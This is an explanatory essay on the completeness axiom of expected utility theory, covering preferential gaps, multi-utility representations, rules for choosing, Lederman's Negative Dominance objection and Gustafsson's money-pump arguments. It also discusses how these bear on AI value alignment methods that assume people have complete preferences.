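# The completeness axiom and the assumption that people have coherent preferences in AI value alignment

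## What does the completeness axiom require?

The completeness axiom is one of four conditions at the base of expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. A person satisfies it if, for any two options, she prefers the first, prefers the second, or finds them exactly equal. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that anyone who satisfies all four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a single numerical function, her utility function. Economists built much of their field on that result. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, later adopted the same model of a person, and many of their methods train a machine to learn her utility function from her behaviour.

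The questions of whether people satisfy the completeness axiom and whether they should are older than AI. The answers depend on what the axiom requires, which is more than its short wording suggests.

### The four axioms

The theory starts from outcomes, the ways things may turn out, such as spending an evening at a concert, at the cinema or at home. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, such as a 60 per cent chance of the concert and a 40 per cent chance of staying at home. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability one. A person's preference relation, written ≽, describes how she ranks lotteries. L ≽ M means that she ranks L at least as high as M. If L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, she strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. If L ≽ M and M ≽ L, she is indifferent between them, written L ~ M.

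Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, in their usual modern form, are these:

1. Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. Someone who has to pick between the cinema and an evening at home can name one or call them exactly equal. "I can't say" is not among the permitted answers.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Someone who ranks the concert above the cinema, and the cinema above staying in, ranks the concert above staying in.
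3. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the lottery pL + (1 − p)N is exactly as good as M. A traveller likes the fast train best, the slow bus less, and a night stranded at the station least. At some odds, a gamble between the train and the night at the station is as good to her as the bus.
4. Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above zero. A diner who prefers soup to salad also prefers "soup on heads, bread on tails" to "salad on heads, bread on tails", since tails brings bread in either case.

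Completeness requires a person to rank any two options, with ties allowed. Together with transitivity, it puts all options in a single ranking. Ten certain outcomes already make 45 pairs, and there are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The person needs a ranking that covers all these outcomes and lotteries, including those she will never face.

### From a ranking to numbers

Ranking outcomes that are certain does not by itself yield meaningful utilities. If a person ranks the concert first, the cinema second and home third, the utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 fit her ranking, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. For this reason, a school of economists called the ordinalists wanted to give up numerical utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this was a serious threat to expected utility, which is a probability-weighted average of numerical utilities. In 1926, the philosopher Frank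 Ramsey solved the problem by using choices under uncertainty, which provide more information than the order of the outcomes. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version of it with Morgenstern.

Their method assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, the concert, and 0 to the worst, staying at home. An interviewer then offers the person a choice between the cinema for certain and a lottery that yields the concert with probability p and an evening at home otherwise. At p = 0.9 she takes the lottery; at p = 0.2 she takes the cinema. The interviewer adjusts p until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at p = 0.6, the utility of the cinema is 0.6.

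Her ranking of other lotteries follows by arithmetic. For example, an even chance of the cinema or home has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. A 25 per cent chance of the concert, and otherwise home, has an expected utility of 0.25, so she prefers the even chance. This follows from the axioms because she can swap the cinema for the lottery that she finds equally good. The even chance of the cinema then becomes a 30 per cent chance of the concert, which she prefers to a 25 per cent chance. The general proof repeats this swap for every outcome.

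All of this depends on her being able to name the point of equality when the interviewer asks for it. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1962) imagined a man who won't name one. He prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but if the odds are reversed, he prefers the lottery. His preference switches somewhere between those odds, but he is unwilling to fix the break-even point more precisely. On a scale where tea is 1 and coffee is 0, his answers place cocoa somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Further questions don't narrow the range, so an interviewer who records a single value, such as 0.5, is choosing it for him.

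*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) uses the width of such a range to measure how incomplete a person's preferences are. Suppose a person prefers a lottery to any sum below 30 dollars, prefers any sum above 45 dollars to the lottery, and has no preference between the lottery and the sums in between. Her incompleteness at that lottery is then 15 dollars. For someone with complete preferences, it is zero at every lottery, because a single sum separates the amounts she likes less than the lottery from those she likes more.

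### What the utility function represents

Even where the calibration succeeds, the resulting function represents only a ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that some function exists whose expected value reproduces the person's preferences. They did not claim that she consults it, feels it or wants to maximise it. The interviewer could have set the ends of the scale at 0 and 100 instead, and the cinema would have scored 60, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers to the same temperature. Because the choice of scale is arbitrary, the theorem offers no way to compare one person's 0.6 with another's 0.4.

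Utility need not be proportional to money. Someone whose whole savings are 1,000 dollars may refuse to bet them on a 20 per cent chance of 10,000 dollars, although the gamble pays 2,000 dollars on average. Her refusal violates no axiom and means only that u(1,000) is larger than 0.2 × u(10,000) + 0.8 × u(0).

Conversely, anyone who maximises the expected value of some function satisfies all four axioms. Her preferences are complete because, for any two options, either one has a higher expected value or the two are equal. So if a person cannot rank even one pair of options, no single utility function reproduces her preferences, though a set of several may.

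### Indifference and preferential gaps

A person who says she has no preference between two options may mean that she is indifferent, so the two are exactly equal for her, or that she has a preferential gap, so she has no ranking of them at all. Completeness permits indifference but excludes preferential gaps, which philosophers also call incomparability or incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the example of choosing between studying to become a lawyer and studying to become a philosopher, where neither option seems to be at least as good as the other.

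The usual way to tell them apart is the small-improvement test. It starts with two options, A and B, neither of which the person prefers, and a slightly improved version of A, called A+, which she clearly prefers to A. She then compares A+ with B. If A and B are equal to her, transitivity requires her to prefer A+ to B. Two identical banknotes are equal in this sense, because anybody would take the one with a penny added. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B are not equal to her, and she has a gap in her preferences.

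The best-known case comes from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. A student of his had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his elderly mother. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies the test to this student. Suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. He fully understands the improvement but remains as torn as before. If he had valued the two options equally, this small improvement would have made him choose to fight.

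Wang adds that better information would not help the student. Even if he knew precisely how much he would achieve as a soldier and how miserable his mother would be without him, the choice would still be hard, because the difficulty lies in weighing such different values. Gaps can also occur in minor choices, such as Wang's example of choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper.

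Karni and Vierø describe a patient who has to choose between two treatments. She can expect 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life from the first, and 15 more years at 90 per cent from the second. A health economist who multiplies years by quality gets 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, and so ranks the first higher. But this calculation sets a rate of exchange between length and quality of life, and the patient may not have one. Adding a month to either treatment may well leave her just as undecided.

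The same two economists define the distinction formally. They start from strict preference alone and count a person as indifferent between two options only if exactly the same options are better than each of them. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so the person is not indifferent between A and B. The small-improvement test is in effect a search for an option that is better than one of the two but not the other.

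Counting every "I can't decide" as indifference preserves completeness but can violate transitivity. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) recounts that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, discussed how difficult it is to tell indifference from incompleteness and then chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". That relation is automatically complete, because nobody strictly prefers A to B and B to A at once, so at least one of them is not preferred to the other. But the relation is not transitive for Sartre's student. He does not prefer the improved war option to staying, or staying to the original war option, yet he does prefer the improved war option to the original one. If completeness is made true by definition in this way, gaps in preference have to be ruled out by assuming transitivity.

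Philosophers dispute how much the test proves. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that it cannot tell incomparability from vagueness. "Better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, in which case it is indeterminate whether A+ is better than B. That is a weaker finding than that A+ is definitely not better. A minority of philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that one option is better, or the two are equal, and the person does not know which. These disagreements change little for an interviewer who wants a number today, because on every view the person cannot supply it. They matter more to someone with time to investigate, who could discover a hidden ranking if the epistemicists are right but, if Wang is right, would find none until the student creates one by deliberating.

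### Why choices hide gaps

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices instead of asking about them. In the revealed preference approach of Paul Samuelson and John Hicks, a consumer who buys 3 apples and 4 oranges, when they could also have afforded 5 apples and 2 oranges, is taken to prefer the first basket. Wang points out that this framework assumes completeness from the start, so it doesn't allow for baskets the consumer cannot rank. A shopper who could not rank the two baskets might still buy one of them, and the purchase alone would not reveal that they had no preference.

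Observing more choices does not easily reveal a gap in someone's preferences. Suppose a person has no ranking of A and B. She picks B over A+, an improved version of A, and on another day picks A over B. She also picks A+ over A, as anyone would. An observer who reads each choice as a preference will infer a cycle in which she prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A. He will conclude that she is inconsistent, made a mistake, or changed her tastes. But she may have chosen between A and B only because she had to pick one.

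The standard defence of the axiom starts from the necessity of choosing. Blume and colleagues quote it as "people, in the end, make choices". A contributor to *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, a forum thread about the use of the axiom in writing on AI, applied the same idea to machines, arguing that a real system will do something when offered a choice. Another contributor proposed giving the agent a button for each of two states of the world and a third that picks between them at random, to represent indifference. On this proposal, whatever the agent presses counts as its preference, so the ordering is complete by definition.

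How much completeness requires depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness is almost trivially true and so tells us little about the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists instead think a preference is a kind of judgement that explains a choice and is distinct from it. On this view, completeness is a substantial claim about people and may be false. A newer version of the entry cites recent work by Thoma and by Vredenburgh defending the first view, known as revealed preference, at least for empirical economics, where the aim is to describe and predict what people buy. Blume and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that a theory of consistent choice may leave out indecision, but that it would be strange for a theory meant to describe tastes to do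 so.

The behavioural reading is good enough for forecasting the demand for oranges, but it is much less useful for acting on a person's behalf, because a choice she made only because she had to choose does not show which option she thinks is better.

### Early doubts, and the route into AI alignment

Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the completeness axiom, though they conceded that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for a person who can neither say which of two alternatives she prefers nor call them equally desirable. Karni and Vierø open their paper by quoting this concession.

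Aumann wrote in 1962 that, of all the axioms of utility theory, completeness "is perhaps the most questionable". He thought that, like the others, it describes real life inaccurately, but unlike the others, he also found it hard to accept as a standard that people should live up to. Some choices are highly hypothetical, and a person may feel that she cannot reach an honest decision about a situation she will never be in. Others are too complex for intuition, and she may prefer not to decide. Aumann then developed a utility theory without the axiom. Those who defend completeness as a standard of rationality reply mainly with money pumps, which are series of trades that a person finds acceptable one by one but that leave her worse off by her own standards.

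Hypothetical cases became the normal ones in writing on AI, because authors commonly define a utility function over whole states of the world. A reader puzzled by this started the forum thread by asking how anyone could compare a world in which the only food is peach ice cream with a world in which Shakespeare never existed. He insisted that being unable to compare them is very different from being indifferent between them. Someone replied that he could compare them if he tried, since Shakespeare is just one writer, whereas the other world lacks almost all foods. This is a fair point, as some comparisons that look impossible turn out to be possible after a moment's thought. Another contributor held that completeness matters only for the comparisons likely to come up in the given problem. That is surely enough for choosing a route to work, but it is less reassuring for a general-purpose system,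 because its designers cannot list in advance the choices it will face.

Engineers also assume completeness for practical reasons. Wang describes how a self-driving car's planning software adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, then selects the path with the best total. The software satisfies completeness because these totals rank every pair of paths, though nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement. Reward models satisfy it for the same reason, since developers train them on human judgements to give each output of an AI system a single number.

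The most influential statement of the programme for alignment as a whole comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles for beneficial machines. A machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. It should initially be uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

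The principles do not mention completeness, but the usual mathematics assumes it. To maximise, the machine needs an option that ranks at least as high as every other. If a person's preferences have gaps, there may be no such option, only several that nothing beats. This problem remains if the machine is uncertain only about which utility function the person has. Every candidate function ranks every pair of options, so the machine can grow more and more confident of a ranking that does not exist. Learning from behaviour can increase that confidence. Sartre's student will eventually either leave for the war or stay with his mother. If he leaves, a machine that assumes he had a ranking all along will conclude that he ranked the Free French above her.

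## What replaces the utility function when completeness fails?

No single utility function can describe a person with preferential gaps, but a set of functions can. Each function ranks every pair of options. The person prefers one option to another when every function ranks the first higher, and has a gap when the functions disagree.

Two utility functions describe the preferences of Aumann's cocoa drinker, for example. Both give tea 1 and coffee 0, but the first gives cocoa 0.25 and the second gives it 0.75. A lottery with an 80 per cent chance of tea, and otherwise coffee, scores 0.8 on both functions, which is more than cocoa scores on either, so he prefers the lottery. A lottery with an even chance of tea or coffee scores 0.5, which is more than cocoa on the first function but less on the second, so he does not rank that lottery against cocoa.

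### Imprecise tastes

In general, if U is the set of functions and E[u(L)] is the expected utility of lottery L on the function u, the rule is:

L ≽ M exactly when E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)] for every u in U.

Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation. If U contains only one function, the representation is ordinary expected utility. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) attribute the approach to Aumann and call it a theory of imprecise tastes, because the probabilities are fixed and only the value the person places on each outcome is unsettled. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note that von Neumann and Morgenstern had a similar idea but did not develop it.

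Most of the original theory still holds without completeness. Preferences represented by a set of utility functions are transitive, because if L scores at least as high as M on every function, and M at least as high as N, then L scores at least as high as N on every function. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion shrinks the difference between them by the same factor on every function, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

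Continuity has to change, however, because the original version requires an exact break-even point between a lottery and a sure outcome, and the cocoa drinker has none. Suppose a person prefers every mixture of L and M to N, as long as the mixture contains some L, however little. A weaker version of continuity requires only that she then rank M at least as high as N. Aumann considered even this too strong for his purposes and required only that she not prefer N to M.

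The converse, that anyone who satisfies the remaining axioms has such a set of functions, is harder to prove. The best-known proof is in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. It applies when the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of outcomes does. Dubra and colleagues also proved that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, though different sets can still represent the same preferences. Karni and Vierø point out that adding weighted averages of functions already in the set doesn't change the preferences it represents, because where two functions agree on a ranking, their average agrees as well.

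McCarthy and colleagues found a limit to results of this kind. Independence and the weaker continuity condition guarantee a set of utility functions when the list of outcomes is finite or countable, but not when there are uncountably many outcomes, such as every possible sum of money. The exceptions must be rather complicated, though, and are unlikely to matter when modelling a choice between a few jobs.

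### An example with two functions

Suppose a person is choosing a job. One of her utility functions gives most weight to pay, and the other to free time.

| Job | First function (mostly pay) | Second function (mostly free time) |
|---|---|---|
| A: long hours at a bank | 10 | 2 |
| A+: the same job with a small rise and an extra week's holiday | 11 | 3 |
| B: part-time work in a library | 4 | 9 |
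| C: an ordinary office job | 6 | 5 |

A+ scores higher than A on both functions, so she prefers A+ to A. Both A and A+ score higher than B on the first function and lower on the second, so she ranks neither of them against B. The small-improvement test is used to detect this pattern.

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Adding 10 and 2 to give A a total of 12 would assume an exchange rate between the columns, and she has none.

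The same table could also describe someone who has a complete ranking that an adviser has not yet discovered. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe methods for that situation. The adviser considers every model of the client's preferences that fits what she has said so far, and recommends one option over another only if it ranks higher in all of them. Further questions rule out more models and may eventually leave just one. If the client has a real gap in her preferences, questions will not narrow the models to one unless they lead her to form a preference.

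### Imprecise beliefs

A person may also be unable to rank two options because she does not know how likely their outcomes are. Nielsen and Rigotti designed an experiment to separate imprecise beliefs from imprecise tastes as sources of incompleteness. They give the example of someone choosing between two insurance policies, who may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill in the coming year (a matter of belief) or how much risk she is willing to bear (a matter of taste).

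The economist Truman Bewley modelled imprecise beliefs with one utility function u and a set Π of probability distributions. For two options f and g whose outcomes depend on uncertain events:

f ≽ g exactly when E<sub>π</sub>[u(f)] ≥ E<sub>π</sub>[u(g)] for every π in Π.

In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) considers a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. A bet that pays 4 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility between 1.12 and 2.8. Someone who knows nothing more about the coin prefers the bet to a guaranteed 1 unit and prefers a guaranteed 3 units to the bet, but cannot rank the bet against a guaranteed 2 units.

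Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) combined the two models:

f ≽ g exactly when E<sub>π</sub>[u(f)] ≥ E<sub>π</sub>[u(g)] for every u in U and every π in Π.

With only one probability distribution in Π, this is the theory of imprecise tastes. With only one utility function in U, it is Bewley's.

The combined formula pairs every belief with every taste, though some of those pairs may not apply to a given case. Suppose a patient is torn between two doctors who estimate the risks differently and disagree about what matters in life. Her situation involves only two pairs, each doctor's estimate with that doctor's values, but the formula also pairs each doctor's estimate with the other's values. She may then fail to rank treatments on which both doctors agree. *The shape of incomplete preferences* develops a representation that uses sets of belief-taste pairs. According to *Desirability and the birth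 of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015), splitting the pairs into one set of beliefs and one set of tastes requires an extra axiom, and different authors have used different versions of it.

Karni and Vierø show how to measure imprecise beliefs separately from imprecise tastes. They compare a bet on an event with lotteries with the same prizes and stated odds. In the coin example, the person has no preference between a bet on heads and any lottery with a 28 to 70 per cent chance of winning. The width of this range, 42 percentage points, measures how imprecise her beliefs are, and it does not depend on the size of the prizes or her attitude to risk. Imprecise tastes matter less as the stakes shrink, because almost nobody's attitude to risk affects how they bet a few cents.

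### Rules for choosing

When no option ranks at least as high as all the others, the representation alone does not determine what a person should choose. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in such cases.

Maximality rules out an option only if another available option beats it on every utility function. If the jobs on offer are A, B and C, it rules out none of them. A does best on the first function and B does best on the second. C beats B on the first and A on the second, so neither beats it on both.

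E-admissibility is stricter. It keeps an option only if that option is best under some weighting of the functions. Let the first function have weight w and the second 1 − w. The three jobs then score as follows:

- A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
- B: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w
- C: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w

C scores at least as high as A only if w is at most 3/7, and at least as high as B only if w is at least 2/3. No weight satisfies both conditions, so E-admissibility rejects C. It keeps B, which is best for weights below 7/13, and A, which is best for weights above that.

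One argument for rejecting C, even though no other job beats it, is that the person could toss a fair coin between A and B. The toss has an expected utility of 7 on the first function and 5.5 on the second, while C scores 6 and 5. Troffaes makes the same argument with his biased coin. Maximality keeps an option that pays a sure 2.35. But a person could instead choose at random between two other options, with a 20 per cent chance of taking a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and an 80 per cent chance of taking a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Her expected payoff is then 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes tentatively concludes that the sure 2.35 should not count as optimal.

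The two rules agree when there are only two options or when the person can choose any random mixture of the options. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes that both amount to maximising expected utility when there is a single probability distribution and a single utility function. A third rule, which Troffaes calls Γ-maximin, picks the option with the best worst case. In his example it selects the sure 2.35, which E-admissibility rejects because of the random mixture, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of functions.

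Under Bewley's rule, a person's choice depends on her status quo. She keeps what she has unless an alternative is better on every function and every probability distribution in her sets. If she already has job C, she turns down both A and B, although she could not have chosen C in the first place under E-admissibility. If she has A, she accepts A+ but refuses B.

Karni and Vierø call this inertia and work out how strong it is in a simple market. An investor who dislikes risk holds equal amounts of two securities. One pays a dollar if an event happens, and the other pays a dollar if it does not. If she thinks the event is exactly 50 per cent likely, she will want to trade unless the two securities cost the same. If her probabilities range from 28 to 70 per cent, as with Troffaes's coin, she can keep what she has as long as the first security costs between about 0.39 and 2.33 times as much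 as the second. An observer who assumed a single probability would have to conclude that her belief had changed each time the price moved and she did not trade.

### Lederman's objection

The argument against job C has a weakness. A coin toss between A and B has higher expected utility than C on both functions, but the person will end up with either A or B, and she prefers neither of them to C. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has developed a general challenge to expected multi-utility from cases like this.

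Take an even lottery over two prizes that score (10, 0) and (0, 10) on her two functions. Its expected utility is (5, 5), so according to multi-utility theory she prefers it to a sure outcome that scores (4, 4). But she doesn't prefer either prize to the sure outcome. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, remarks that a consumer never takes a lottery home, only whichever of its outcomes comes up. He proposes a principle that rules out such preferences:

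Negative Dominance is the principle that if a lottery f is preferred to a lottery g, then at least one possible outcome of f is preferred to at least one possible outcome of g.

The support of a lottery is the set of outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero. A person may prefer lottery f to lottery g only if she prefers some outcome in the support of f to some outcome in the support of g. This requirement is hard to dispute if her preferences are complete. If she prefers no outcome in the support of f to any in the support of g, completeness implies that she ranks every outcome of g at least as high as every outcome of f, so it would be absurd for her to prefer f.

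One might respond that averaging is to blame, because an average ignores which gains and losses come together. Lederman's main theorem shows that the conflict runs deeper. He imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. She prefers neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) to keeping what she has. Lederman assumes only that she averages gambles in one fruit at a time, and that she satisfies independence. The proof then takes four steps:

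1. A coin toss that wins or loses her four apples is exactly as good to her as no change. So is a toss that wins or loses her four oranges.
2. By independence, an even chance of facing one toss or the other is also as good as no change. It has four equally likely results: (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Now improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4), and (0, −4) to (4, −4). Since she wants more of both fruits, independence makes the improved lottery strictly better than no change.
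4. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) varies only in oranges, so it is as good as (4, −2). Likewise, an even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4). By independence, an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) is strictly better than no change.

Negative Dominance rules out this last preference, because the consumer prefers neither result to no change. Lederman shows that the same conflict arises under weaker assumptions, which allow her to be averse to risk and to accept some trades between the fruits, as long as gaps remain for trades in both directions.

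Expected multi-utility always satisfies independence, because every set of utility functions does, so its defender must either give up Negative Dominance or deny that a person may rank gambles in a single good by the average amount they yield. Lederman proves that a set of utilities can satisfy Negative Dominance if it contains every function on which more fruit is never worse. But someone with these preferences could rank very little. She would have no preference between a coin toss for ten apples and a sure four, since some functions in her set put all the value on having at least four apples and others put it all on having at least five.

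Lederman instead explores keeping Negative Dominance and weakening independence. In his theory, the consumer values a lottery at its average only if she can rank all its possible outcomes against one another. If a lottery's outcomes are improved and their probabilities stay the same, she prefers the improved lottery. He proves that these conditions are consistent with Negative Dominance. Independence then fails in step 2, since an even chance of two gambles, each as good as no change, need not be as good as no change. Lederman acknowledges that this failure needs a new justification, because the usual explanation, that people value security, does not seem to apply. He also has not found a simple utility formula for the theory.

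The case for Negative Dominance rests on the intuition that one lottery cannot be better than another if none of its outcomes is better. On a similar principle, a person should not prefer f to g if she would not prefer f's outcome to g's however a coin lands. Suppose f yields (1, 2) on heads and (2, 1) on tails, while g yields (2, 0) on heads and (0, 2) on tails. She cannot rank the two outcomes on heads, or the two on tails, so this principle rules out preferring f. But (2, 1) is clearly better than (2, 0), and (1, 2) is clearly better than (0, 2), so f offers better prizes at the same odds. The philosopher Caspar Hare described this kind of conflict in 2010. Negative Dominance avoids it by comparing every outcome of f with every outcome of g, but the conflict somewhat weakens the intuition behind Negative Dominance.

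Repetition also favours the multi-utility view. If the consumer takes the toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) a hundred times, she will almost certainly end up with more apples and more oranges than if she had refused every toss because she prefers neither result. This argument carries little weight for choices made only once, such as Sartre's student's choice between his mother's happiness and the war, because the gains and losses have no chance to average out.

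## Is it irrational to have incomplete preferences?

A person with preferential gaps can usually handle a single choice. If the jobs A, A+ and B from the earlier example are all on offer, she rules out A, because A+ is better, and takes either A+ or B. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) argues that the pattern behind the small-improvement test need not be a problem for rational choice. It adds that the pattern is arguably a problem only if the person's preferences are complete, because it would then violate transitivity. The main argument that gaps are irrational therefore concerns a series of choices.

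### The money pump

Suppose she has an offer of A+, the improved bank job. A recruiter lets her swap it for B, the library job. She ranks neither job above the other, so she may accept. He then lets her swap B for A, the original bank job, and she may accept again for the same reason. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with A, even though she prefers the A+ she started with.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) requires arguments of this kind to assume that the person knows all the trades in advance. Otherwise her loss might show only that the recruiter knew more than she did. Even with this condition, he doesn't think the two swaps show that incomplete preferences are irrational, because nothing forces her to make them both. She may stop at B, having only exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson therefore uses the two swaps to derive a rule of caution, and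 then uses that rule to build a money pump that does force her to take a loss.

The derivation has four premises:

1. The Irrationality of Single Sourings: knowingly going from A+ to B and then to A is an irrational series of choices. (A souring is a version of an option that is worse in one respect and otherwise the same.)
2. Rational Decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, but the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
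3. Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead, so options she has passed up make no difference.
4. Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what she in fact does later.

If her preferences are rational, one of the two swaps must be irrational. Swapping B for A can't be, because by then A+ is gone and she has no preference between the two remaining jobs. So swapping A+ for B must be irrational. Since the rationality of that swap can't depend on what she does next, it is irrational even if she would have stopped at B. In general, she should never give up an option if doing so may leave her with a worse version of it and cannot leave her with anything better.

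Now suppose that she holds the plain bank job, and that a few hundred dollars would not settle her choice between it and the library. The recruiter has four offers, which he makes one at a time until she accepts one:

1. Keep the bank job and pay 100 dollars.
2. Keep the bank job and pay 200 dollars.
3. Swap it for the library job at no charge.
4. Swap it for the library job and pay 100 dollars.

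She could keep the bank job for free by turning down all four offers, but she reasons backwards from the last one. At offer 4, she has no preference between the library job minus 100 dollars and the bank job, so she might choose either. At offer 3, waiting may leave her with the library job minus 100 dollars and can't lead to anything she prefers to the library job, so she cautiously accepts the library job. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the bank job minus 200 dollars and the library job, and again she might choose either. This means that at offer 1, waiting may cost her 200 dollars instead of 100 and can't lead to anything she prefers, so she accepts. She pays 100 dollars for a job she already had because she follows the same cautious rule that protected her from the two swaps.

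This pump needs six more premises:

- Backward induction: she predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least as long as she has made no irrational choice.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could keep for free.
- Preferential Invulnerability: if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation.
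- Possibility: the situation with the four offers could arise.
- Weak Insensitivity to Souring: a gap survives some small worsening of at least one of the options. Gustafsson stipulates this, because it is what separates a gap from indifference.
- Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity: if a gap survives some worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other.

Under Preferential Invulnerability, it doesn't matter that nobody is likely to meet such a recruiter. Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational should not depend on the luck of her circumstances. He doesn't claim that gaps in preferences tend to cost people money. She also doesn't have to go through every pair of options in advance, because he takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if she were to compare them. He points out that a calculator similarly stores a procedure for working out sums,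 not the answer to every one.

Much of the case for expected utility depends on the argument for completeness. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, for continuity and for the full version of independence all assume completeness, although his argument against cyclic preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) does not.

### A rule that blocks the pump

A person with gaps in her preferences can protect herself simply by never taking an option worse than one she has already passed up. If she swaps A+ for B, she then keeps B. With the four offers, she will not pay 200 dollars for the bank job after refusing it at 100, or pay 100 for the library job after turning it down at no charge. She ends up with one job or the other and pays nothing.

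The rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that she looks ahead and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she gives up A+ for a later choice between X and Y. Because she looks ahead, she does this only if at least one of them, say X, is not worse than A+. If Y is worse than A+, the rule makes her take X. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she can't prefer Y to X. If she did, she would also prefer A+ to X, since she prefers A+ to Y, but X is not worse than A+.

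Someone with cyclic preferences has no such protection. In Gustafsson's money pump for cyclic preferences, she can avoid paying only if she sticks to a plan that she will later prefer to abandon. Money pumps are therefore a much better argument against cyclic preferences than against incomplete ones.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalises the rule as Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent considers the plans still open to it and discards any that it ranks below another. It then discards any that it ranks below a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never follows a plan that is worse than another it could have followed. The result holds whether the agent picks the best plan at each step or reasons backwards from the end. With backward reasoning, it also holds under uncertainty, even when the probability of an event depends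 on what the agent plans to do afterwards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) draws on this and other work to argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

### Memory and sunk costs

The rule works only for someone who remembers what she has passed up. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions Gustafsson's assumption that agents have no memory. In practice, nobody remembers every option she has ever declined. But Gustafsson stipulates that the agent foresees the entire series of trades, and someone who can foresee four offers can surely remember one. If she does forget, her loss results from forgetting and is weak evidence that her preferences are irrational.

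Gustafsson's more serious objection is that the rule makes her choices depend on the past. Imagine two women with the same tastes, each choosing between the library job and the plain bank job. One has just passed up A+, and the other was never offered it. The rule allows only the second woman to take the bank job, although both face the same two options. For Gustafsson, the lost chance of A+ is a sunk cost, so it should not influence the choice. He discusses a similar policy, the Conservative Approach, on which you follow your adopted plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He accepts that this policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he sees nothing irrational in departing from a plan when you have no preference for keeping to it.

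The comparison with sunk costs is not quite fair. Reasoning from sunk costs is a mistake because it leads people to choose what they like less, as when someone sits through a dull film because she has paid for the ticket. The woman who passed up A+ has no preference between the remaining jobs, so she can base her decision on that earlier choice without ending up with a job she likes less.

Her defender could also grant that each swap is permissible on its own and say that only the combination is irrational, which means giving up Rational Decomposition. Gustafsson defends this premise by asking how a rule about the whole series could guide anyone, given that people only choose at a particular moment. A reasonable answer is that she can adopt a plan before the first choice and remember it at the second. The pump then gives her a good reason to plan ahead, but not to fill the gaps in her preferences.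 Isaac Levi went further and held that arguments from losses over a series of choices are never valid. Rabinowicz disputes this in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*.

### Would she gain by completing her preferences?

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write on AI alignment, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences will follow strategies that are worse by its own standards than others available to it, and that it would gain by completing its preferences.

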